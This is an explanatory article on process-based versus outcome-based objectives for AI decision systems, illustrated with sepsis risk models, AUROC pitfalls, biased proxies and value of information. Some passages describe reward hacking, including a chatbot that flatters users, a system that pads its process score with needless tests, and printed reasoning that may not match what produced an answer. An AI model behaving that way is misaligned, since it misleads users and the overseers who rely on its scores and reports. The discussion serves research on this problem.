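# Rewarding the process rather than the outcome of AI decisions

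## What does it mean to reward the process of a decision rather than its outcome?

An outcome-based objective scores an AI system that makes decisions, or advises the people who make them, only on the final result, such as a correct diagnosis, a repaid loan or a patient's survival. A process-based objective scores the steps by which the system reached its decision, given the information it had at each step. The two scores often agree, but they differ when luck strongly affects the result. The choice between them matters in practice when results arrive late or never. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, is a good example because the early signs are ambiguous, delay is dangerous, and a sensible decision can still lead to a bad outcome.

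Suppose two systems assess a patient with undiagnosed sepsis, who has a fever and a fast heartbeat two days after an operation. One system reads only the temperature chart and outputs "sepsis". The other requests a blood count and a lactate test (lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen), and both results are normal. It puts the chance of sepsis at 8%, advises against antibiotics for now and asks the doctor on duty to examine the patient within two hours.

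| What earns a point | Guessing system | Careful system |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: the diagnosis was correct | 1 | 0 |
| Process: requested the tests that the signs called for | 0 | 1 |
| Process: gave a probability in line with the results | 0 | 1 |
| Process: passed a doubtful case to a doctor | 0 | 1 |

Outcome-based objectives distinguish good procedure from luck more reliably over many patients than over one. Suppose the guessing system is right 60% of the time and the careful one 90%, and that their errors are independent. On any single patient, the guesser does better with a probability of 6% (0.6 × 0.1), the careful system does better with a probability of 36%, and they tie in the remaining 58%. Over a thousand patients, though, they will be right about 600 and 900 times. Luck averages out, so the outcome score rewards good procedure without anyone having to define it. The case for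 scoring the process therefore has to rest on there being too few cases, results that come too late, or a measure of the result that a system can raise without helping anybody.

### Objectives, rewards and proxies

An objective is the quantity that developers train a system to maximise, or by which they judge it. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training, the system tries out actions and receives a number, called the reward, after some or all of them. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The resulting rule for picking an action in each situation is the system's policy. The algorithm has access only to the reward, not to what the designers intended when they chose it.

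That number is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. A hospital cares about a patient's health over many years, but it can more easily record whether the patient left alive. When the proxy and the aim differ, a system can do well on the proxy but badly on the aim. This is usually called reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that, after training on human ratings, tells users what they would like to hear.

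Process scores are also proxies, so a system that earns a point for every test it requests can raise its score by requesting tests that patients don't need.

### The two objectives as formulas

Write $h_t$ for the history at step $t$, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and $a_t$ for the action it takes there: request a test, state a probability, call a doctor, give a diagnosis. The policy $\pi$ picks $a_t$ on the basis of $h_t$. After the last step, $T$, comes the final result $z$, which covers both the diagnosis and what the patient turned out to have. The two objectives are then

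$$J_{\text{outcome}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(z)\big]$$

$$J_{\text{process}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(h_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over patients and chance events when the system follows $\pi$, $R$ scores a result and $q$ scores a step. The objectives differ in the input to the scoring function. $R$ takes the result $z$ as input, while $q$ excludes it and anything else that became known after step $t$. A doctor who grades the advice to hold back antibiotics must consider the normal blood values and ignore the culture that grew bacteria the next morning.

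The sum in the second formula hides a choice. A policy that maximises the whole sum may take a poor step now because it sets up well-scored steps later, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for exactly such opportunities. At each step it maximises

$$q(h_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,q(h_k,a_k)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. Farquhar and colleagues propose dropping the second term, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. Each action then has to earn its own score, and any concern for the future must come from the overseer, who builds into $q$ an estimate of how useful the step will prove.

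Somebody also has to supply $q$, which is much of the work. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, discusses a system that decides whether an insurance claim goes to ordinary handling or to a specialist. An insurer can check the system's choices against labels on old claims, but the consequences of a claim may take years to unfold, two experts may label the same claim differently, and labels based on results will count lucky mistakes as correct. The insurer can instead check whether the system combines its information according to a stated standard. Helzner's example is expected utility, which assigns each possible consequence a probability and a value and selects the option with the highest probability-weighted value. An evaluator can then vary the probabilities or the stakes in a case and see whether the choices shift as the standard requires, without using labels.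 However, the evaluator must first commit to a standard, and people disagree about standards as well. Helzner treats this check as a supplement to measuring accuracy, which seems right, because a system that performs badly against carefully made labels has a problem even if its choices look consistent.

### Three meanings of "process-based"

Researchers use "process-based" for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

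Rewarding the process of a decision most commonly means grading its steps instead of its result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on grade-school arithmetic problems. Their outcome-based methods used only the final number, while their process-based methods used the individual lines of working. They also counted correct answers that contained at least one wrong step, because teachers tend to miss bad working more easily when the final answer is right. In the best earlier result they cite, 14% of correct answers had this flaw. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same distinction between rewarding each correct step and rewarding the correct final answer. Both projects trained a second model, called a process reward model, to grade steps in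 place of people.

Grading individual steps does not by itself prevent hindsight from affecting the grades. The people who marked the steps for Uesato and colleagues could see the reference solution. The researchers also trained a grader that scores every step by whether the whole solution ended in the right answer, so its step scores measure the outcome.

Another meaning is judging an action in foresight rather than hindsight, which depends on when the judgement takes place and what the judge has seen. Farquhar and colleagues define approval as an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, and their main condition is that this estimate must not draw on the action's observed consequences. It may come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, a prediction market or a whole research project. The overseer does not need to see any reasoning. *Thoughts on “Process-Based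 Supervision” / MONA* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) discusses a version proposed by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI system might deliberate for five hours, out of human sight and without internet access, and then propose sending a certain email. Auditors judge some of these proposals before anyone acts on them. This counts as process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense, although the auditors do not know what happened during the five hours.

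In the remaining sense, rewarding the process means building the system out of parts that a human can understand. Ought, the research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, compares this to the way engineers came to trust the James Webb Space Telescope. They had never watched such a telescope unfold in space, but they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to a modest task, describing the placebo in a medical trial. The program ranks the paragraphs of the trial's paper by relevance and writes its description from the best ones, so a developer can see whether a bad answer came from choosing the wrong paragraph or misreading the right one. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65%. But the developers refined the program by comparing its answers with answers they already had, so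 the feedback still came from outcomes, even though the parts could be inspected.

Byrnes's objection applies to much more than Karnofsky's version. Hidden computation produces every visible step, so what looks like a process from outside is, on closer inspection, a series of outcomes, and calling it "process-based" is "almost a shell game". The objection is strong against anyone who assumes that the reasoning a system prints is the reasoning it used. For example, the careful system's report may read "normal lactate, hence 8%" when something else in the record produced the figure. The objection is weaker against judging in foresight, which aims to avoid reinforcing actions for consequences that nobody approved, because that aim does not depend on seeing inside the system.

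### Ought's spectrum

Ought's 2022 essay on the subject places systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Ought defines process-based systems as those built on task decompositions that humans can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. Developers optimise outcome-based systems end to end and supervise only the final results. The definition of process-based systems thus combines two of the meanings above, graded steps and understandable parts.

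MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data, is an example of a system trained on outcomes. One of its components predicts the next state from the current state and a move, as a model of the game would. Training adjusts all the components together to increase reward, so this component only has to be useful to the others and need not represent the game in a form a person could interpret.

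Most systems, Ought expects, will end up somewhere between the ends. Its example of a business adviser shows what the middle looks like:

- At the outcome end, developers train a neural network on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires. The adviser learns to favour actions that look good in hindsight.
- At the process end, the adviser imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight, and the supervisor has AI tools for examining each option thoroughly beforehand.
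- In between, the adviser imitates choices that humans made in advance, but where several options look about equally good it lets an opaque predictor of long-term results pick among them.

The middle design carries over fairly easily to a hospital. Doctors would decide which treatments are defensible for each patient, and a model trained on survival would choose from that list. The longer the list, the closer this comes to the outcome end. The model decides very little if the list contains two similar antibiotics, but nearly everything if it contains twenty treatments.

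Ought favours the process end, partly because a capable system may learn to game any measure of outcomes and partly because the outcomes of some tasks can't be observed in time to train on them. For example, waiting thirty years for each result is not a practical way to train a system to forecast consequences thirty years ahead. Ought acknowledges in the essay that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

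### Older versions of the idea

The complaint that people confuse wisdom with good fortune goes back at least to the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld in 1662. Herbert Simon (1976) gave it a more technical form in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, an essay on what economists and psychologists each mean by "rational". He calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the goal within the given constraints. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, a problem with one right solution, however anyone arrives at it. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Simon points out that chess books, after covering the openings, contain mostly procedural advice, such as which features of a position to look for and how to choose which moves to analyse.

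Simon turned to procedure because computation is limited. There is little point in prescribing the best solution to someone who cannot feasibly find it. Decision analysis, the discipline of structuring hard choices with probabilities and values, reached a similar position because outcomes are uncertain. Ronald Howard, whom Matheson (2026) describes in *Engineering Good Decisions* as a founder of the field, held that nobody can judge the quality of a decision by its result. According to a Stanford Engineering profile, Howard rejected the name "decision engineering" because it suggested forcing decisions to come out a certain way. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) notes that poker players use "resulting" as a disparaging word for judging a decision by its outcome. The correct play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%,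 so it will often lose.

Knowing this principle does not seem to stop people from breaking it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of those who have it. The students were given the same odds in both versions of the case, but they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

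Only twenty students took part, and each saw both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. The average ratings still differed, at 1.71 and 0.96, among the few dozen participants who had said that the outcome should not count.

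This bias can affect process scores collected from people. If the doctors who grade a system's steps already know how the patient fared, the outcome will influence their grades, and the objective will be process-based in name only. Baron and Hershey do accept using outcomes in two situations. A judge who cannot tell what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as a hint that something was wrong, particularly if the decision-maker has a motive to conceal it. People can also learn the actual odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. Both situations are common with AI systems, whose workings are hard to inspect and which face the same kind of case thousands of times, so the bias does not justify discarding outcome data.

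The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building judgement in foresight into machines, which he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer should give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences, so consequences still count, but only as far as the overseer can foresee them. Christiano acknowledged that at chess, the agent would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be good. Ought gives Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for the ideas in its own essay.

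### Gathering evidence, stating uncertainty, escalating

The careful system in the sepsis example did three things a designer might want to reward, and some are easier to score in advance than others.

Rewarding the process can mean rewarding a system for gathering evidence before it commits to a decision. In a medical case, a judge can assess this without knowing the outcome by asking whether a test had a reasonable chance of changing the treatment. People don't always judge this well. Baron and Hershey included a case in which a test for a foot infection was worthless because it was so inaccurate that the physician should give the antibiotic whatever the result. Students still rated the decision to order it clearly on the "correct" side of the scale, with averages between 1.15 and 1.40. Training a system on such ratings would teach it to order useless tests.

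It also passed the case to a doctor. Escalating means handing a case to a human, which many papers call "deferring". It differs from abstaining, where the system gives no answer whatever happens next, and from asking, where the system requests more information and then decides for itself. A judge can assess an escalation from the history alone, by considering how thin the evidence was, how much was at stake, and whether a doctor was free. An outcome-based objective can also reward escalation if the score includes what happens to the patient after the handover. If the score counts only the system's own correct diagnoses, the system gets no credit for handing over a case.

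The stated probability is the awkward one. A reviewer can check beforehand whether 8% is a sensible reading of two normal blood tests, but whether it is accurate depends on how many patients with such results turn out to have sepsis. If about eight in every hundred do, the figure was a good one, and no amount of scrutiny at the bedside could have established that. An objective that rewards all three behaviours therefore has to combine the two formulas,

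$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(h_t,a_t)+S(p,y)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the stated probability, $y$ is 1 if the patient has sepsis and 0 if not, and $S$ scores the one against the other. The first term can take its value while the patient is still waiting for the doctor. The second has to wait for the diagnosis, and on this particular patient it would count against the careful system, whose 8% could prove its worth only over a long run of similar cases.

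## What goes wrong when a clinical risk model is judged by one score?

Developers can check a figure such as the careful system's 8% against thousands of past cases in hospital records. They use such records to build risk models, and they often sum up a model's performance in a single number, the AUROC. A model can score well on the AUROC and still direct help to the wrong people, predict only what doctors already suspect, make an untested patient look safe, or lead to treatment decisions that leave patients worse off. Choosing a better outcome to score fixes some of these failures, but fixing the others requires scoring the decision process.

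### How developers build a risk model

A risk model turns the contents of a patient's record into a risk score, a number that estimates the chance of some event. Developers start with past patients and choose a target, meaning the event or quantity to predict, such as "meets the criteria for sepsis during this stay". They choose inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood results, and fit a formula that links the inputs to the target. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the formula is

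$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n)}}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the inputs and $\hat p$ is the estimated risk. A fitting algorithm picks the weights $b_0,\dots,b_n$ so that $\hat p$ is high for past patients who had the event and low for those who did not. The hospital then sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert.

The most widely used sepsis models come from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. Epic released the original, a logistic regression, in 2018. The revised version, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health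 care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

Draw one patient at random from those who had the event and one from those who did not, and call their scores $s^+$ and $s^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\,P(s^+=s^-).$$

Suppose two septic patients score 9 and 4, and three patients without sepsis score 7, 3 and 1. Matching each septic patient with each patient without sepsis gives six pairs. The septic patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

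AUROC is popular because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common the event is, but both properties also limit what it can show. Dividing all five scores by ten would not change their order, so the AUROC would stay the same. AUROC therefore cannot show whether the event happens to eight in a hundred patients given a risk of 8%.

A model's AUROC is also a poor guide to how many alerts will be false. At the University of Michigan, one of four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, the revised Epic model had a respectable AUROC of 0.82. At a threshold that caught 60% of the patients with sepsis, it also flagged about 17% of those without it. Only 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, the model would therefore flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and 163 of the 959 without it, so 13% of the flagged patients would have sepsis.

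The result depends heavily on which patients the evaluators compare. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and it is much easier to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle than above another sick inpatient. The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis, ranging from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions with the same scores and patients.

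Evaluators must also decide which predictions count, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the revised model in several ways on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Using one score per stay, as clinical studies usually do, they found an AUROC of 0.86. That score was the highest in the eight hours before onset for septic patients, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead checked each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When the researchers muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing,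 probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

These low figures probably exaggerate the problem for hospitals that retrain the model. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's version without retraining it locally. Dutta and colleagues used a locally trained version and found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours. The hourly method is also stricter in one respect, because it compares patients at the same point in their stay and so gives the model no credit for most sepsis appearing early. Still, a hospital that bought the model because of the 0.86 figure would have a poor idea of what its nurses would experience.

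Switching from AUROC to plain diagnostic accuracy would not help much. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, imagine a patient with chest discomfort for whom a model gives acid reflux a 52% probability, muscle pain 18% and three dangerous conditions a combined 30%. Reflux is the most likely diagnosis, so a model that reports only reflux scores well on accuracy. But when the risk from each possible diagnosis is weighted by its probability, the patient has a 5.6% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, compared with 0.1% for people who have reflux. The numbers are invented, but any system that passes on only its best guess can hide risk in the same way.

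### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can also predict the wrong target well. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems across the United States used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more.

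Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same risk score, and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The cause was unequal access to care. Suppose two people have equally bad diabetes, but one sees a specialist regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first person above the second and get a perfect score on any measure of cost prediction. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

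The researchers removed most of the bias by working with the manufacturer to retrain the algorithm to predict a measure that combined health with cost. At a given score, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients fell by 84%.

This is the clearest case for repairing an outcome-based objective instead of abandoning it. The designers' mistake was to choose cost as the target. Grading the algorithm's steps would have achieved little, because each was a sensible way to predict cost. Even with the new target, people with poor access to care may look healthier than they are, because a chronic illness enters the record only once a doctor has diagnosed it.

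### Borrowing the doctors' judgement

The original Epic model had a sensible target in sepsis, but much of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors it was supposed to warn. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics. Those orders go into the record, and a model that uses them as inputs will give the patient a higher risk score. If the patient turns out to have sepsis, the prediction counts as correct even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

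Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this at the University of Michigan's hospital, using the scores the original model had produced during 77,582 stays between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. They took the highest score from each stay up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier in steps. In the last comparison, they kept only scores from before the sepsis criteria were met and before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

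| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of septic patients flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't test prediction. The middle row shows the usual way to evaluate such a model, but it includes scores from after a clinician had placed one of these orders. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers removed the scores that came after these orders, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably "encodes,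 perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

Part of the drop may have occurred because early prediction is harder. The typical record of a septic patient held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that perhaps more than half of the decline in Epic's model had nothing to do with its reliance on clinicians' judgement. Either way, Epic's model gave no useful warning at this hospital before the doctors acted.

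The usual checks on a model's data do not detect the problem. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from data leakage, in which a model receives information that did not yet exist at the time of the prediction, such as a diagnosis code entered at discharge. A lactate order from an hour ago is legitimate information, and a model that uses it may be good at ranking patients doctors are already worried about, but it cannot be assumed to work before that worry arises. The article is a viewpoint with no new data, but it cites a result from about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, without vital signs or laboratory results, came close to the published performance of models that used the full record.

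Yang and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a comparison like the one in the table. Moving the cut-off changes which patients remain and how far ahead the model has to predict, so the fall in AUROC does not measure how much the model's performance depended on the doctors. They recommend a more demanding test for anyone who claims that a model detects trouble before clinicians do. Reviewers would read each record as it stood at a given moment, without knowing what later happened to the patient, and judge whether a change was already recognisable. Evaluators could then use these judgements as a better target, comparing the time of the model's alert with the moment when the change was recognisable and with the doctors' first recorded response.

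Epic's revised model does much better than the original. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. When they counted only scores from before the sepsis criteria were met, the revised model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model, which ran in the background on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the revised model's AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site.

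The results from Mass General Brigham are more mixed. Dutta and colleagues found little or no decline in performance when they excluded scores from after the first blood culture or the first antibiotic order. Excluding scores from after the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the sepsis definition used to train the model. They still conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is a generous reading of that drop. In favour of their reading, a second measure, which puts more weight on how many flagged patients really have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same comparison. Such a shift is expected when the cut-off changes the mix of patients.

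So an outcome-based objective can deal with most of this failure if it counts only predictions made early enough to be useful. Developers don't need to grade the model's reasoning for that. Neither of these evaluations was designed to test whether the earlier warnings help patients.

### Mistaking a missing test for good news

Judging a model by the predictions it makes before doctors act still misses the patients for whom doctors never act. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, describe what they call an awareness deadlock. A doctor does not suspect sepsis and orders no tests. The model gives a low score because it has no abnormal results. The low score reassures the doctor, who puts off testing for longer, so in that situation the model is worse than no model.

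The main example is a sepsis model by Delahanty and colleagues with a high AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. Its developers replaced every missing value with −9,999 because this performed better than other methods. A patient without a lactate test was therefore entered with a lactate of −9,999. The model learned how to use that number from past patients, and most past patients without a lactate test were not septic.

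The data that Prasad and colleagues report from their own emergency department show how informative a missing test can be. In the group they used for training, 51% of the patients without sepsis had no lactate measurement, compared with 1% of the patients with sepsis. Take a rule that ignores the results and gives everyone with a lactate test a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. For a yes-or-no rule like this, the AUROC is the average of the share of septic patients it flags and the share of other patients it leaves alone, or

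$$\frac{0.99+0.51}{2}=0.75.$$

The researchers' own model, built from nine measurements and facts available on arrival, reached 0.78 on the same group. A rule that contains no medical information about the patient does almost as well. (Some of the lactate tests came hours after arrival, so a real early-warning system could not have used them all.)

One alternative is to use only information that staff collect from every patient. On patients held back for testing, the arrival model had an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers then added an indicator for serious long-term illness and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had reported fatigue or confusion, which raised the AUROC to 0.83. Both scores are well below Delahanty's, but neither model depends on a doctor already being suspicious. However, trained reviewers answered the questions from the notes, and busy clinicians may answer them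 less carefully.

The researchers in this study did not observe any doctor being falsely reassured by a low score, so the deadlock is a plausible risk, but we don't know how often it happens. Developers seem to have paid it little attention. Prasad and colleagues cite a review of 107 clinical prediction models, none of which accounted for doctors choosing whom to test.

The problem persists in newer models. Epic advises against relying on the revised model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system, so the AUROCs describe only the remaining patients. Their definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed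 would count as not having sepsis, and a low score for that patient would count as a success.

A better target would fix the labels. A hospital could, for example, have physicians review the full records of a random sample of untreated patients, or test some patients at random. But even with perfect labels, no measure of the predictions alone can distinguish between two patients who have the same score but need different things. Suppose 2% of untested patients turned out to have sepsis. A score of 2% would be accurate for each of them, and it might also be accurate for a patient whose lactate and blood count had both come back normal. A cheap test could change the untested patient's treatment, but it would probably give the doctor no new information about the patient with normal results.

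Here the objective has to include the decision process, by scoring whether the system asked for the missing test. Prasad and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that a model built on arrival data may be best used to prompt a lactate test or a second check of vital signs. The worth of such a request depends on its value of information, the expected improvement in the decision from having the result. Withholding the risk score, as the sepsis model COMPOSER does for patients unlike those it was trained on, removes the false reassurance but does not get anyone tested. An outcome-based objective could in principle reward the request too, if the system chose the tests and was evaluated on the patient's later health. But the hospital would then have to find out what happened to the patients everyone had overlooked, and its records are worst for those patients.

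### Predictions that change the outcome

In the examples so far, the predictions have not affected what happens to the patient, but hospitals use risk models to change treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients through the decisions it informs and look more accurate as a result.

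In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to people near the end of life with cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy under the new policy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it helped.

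In an invented example of this effect, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The hospital used to treat everybody, so the model learned survival rates of 60% and 40%. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

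| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only those above 50% | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The AUROC is again the average of two percentages. Under the old policy, 60% of the survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60% of those who died had fast-growing ones, which gives 0.60. Under the new policy, the shares are 60 of 80 (75%) and 80 of 120 (67%), which gives 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better under the new policy, even though twenty more people died within six months.

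van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting, in which patients fall into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment harms neither group and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook, the AUROC cannot fall. The reason is that the policy widens the gap between the groups, either by taking treatment away from the group with the worse outlook or by giving it to the group with the better one. In the first case the model does harm if the treatment was working, and in the second it does good. A rise in AUROC looks the same in both. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so the theorem does not carry over directly. The researchers' simulations, though, produced harmful models with a rising AUROC under quite ordinary assumptions about how well treatments work.

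A useful model's score can fall when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack. If a drug given to the high-risk group halves its heart attacks to 15, the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might withdraw the model even though it had helped prevent 15 heart attacks.

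Checking calibration does not settle whether a model helps patients either. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. In the heart example, it predicts a 30% risk for people whose risk is now 15%. A calibration check would reveal a change in both cases, although outcomes got worse in the first and better in the second. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has changed no outcomes, and so has been useless for making decisions.

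Sepsis models can also influence their own test results through their alerts, which may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility because the hospitals in their study were acting on the revised model's alerts. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the revised model, and all four had already been using alerts from the original model. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham, where the revised model's scores could not affect orders, produced an AUROC in the same range, so the effect is probably small.

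An outcome-based objective fixes the radiotherapy failure if it scores what happens to patients instead of how well the model predicts it. In the example, that score would show survival dropping from 50% to 40%, even if AUROC rose. Survival also changes for other reasons, so the hospital would need a fair comparison, ideally a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the model. Patients come to harm while that evidence accumulates. A reviewer who examined the policy beforehand could have asked whether radiotherapy helps the people who are about to lose it. Asking takes little effort, but it protects patients only if somebody already knows that fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

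## How can an objective reward gathering more evidence?

A flat bonus for every test would lead a system to order unnecessary tests, so the reward for requesting a test should depend on its value of information, which is how much the result is expected to improve the treatment decision. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate this value, and the calculation shows why a system scored on accurate diagnosis may have no reason to order a useful test.

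### What a test is worth

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on allocating scarce health care, expresses the value of information as the difference between two expected utilities. In slightly different notation,

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,y)\mid x\big]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the test result, $a$ is the action, $y$ is the patient's true condition and $u(a,y)$ is the utility of that action for a patient in that condition. The doctor picks the best action after seeing the result in the first term, and without seeing it in the second. The difference can't be negative, because a doctor can always ignore a result, but it is zero if no result would change the action.

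Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis. Missing a case does 100 units of harm, treating someone without sepsis does 20, and correct decisions do none. A test detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 80% of patients without sepsis. Out of 1,000 such patients, 270 will test positive, and 90 of them will have sepsis. Of the 730 who test negative, 10 will have it.

| What the doctor knows | Chance of sepsis | Expected harm if treated | Expected harm if not treated |
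|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| Positive result | 33% | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Negative result | 1.4% | 19.7 | 1.4 |

Without the test, the best choice is not to treat, which has an expected harm of 10. With the test, the doctor treats only after a positive result. Per 1,000 patients, this leaves 10 missed cases and 180 needless treatments, for an average harm of 4.6. The test therefore reduces expected harm by 5.4 units, and a hospital should order it if its price, discomfort and delay together amount to less than that.

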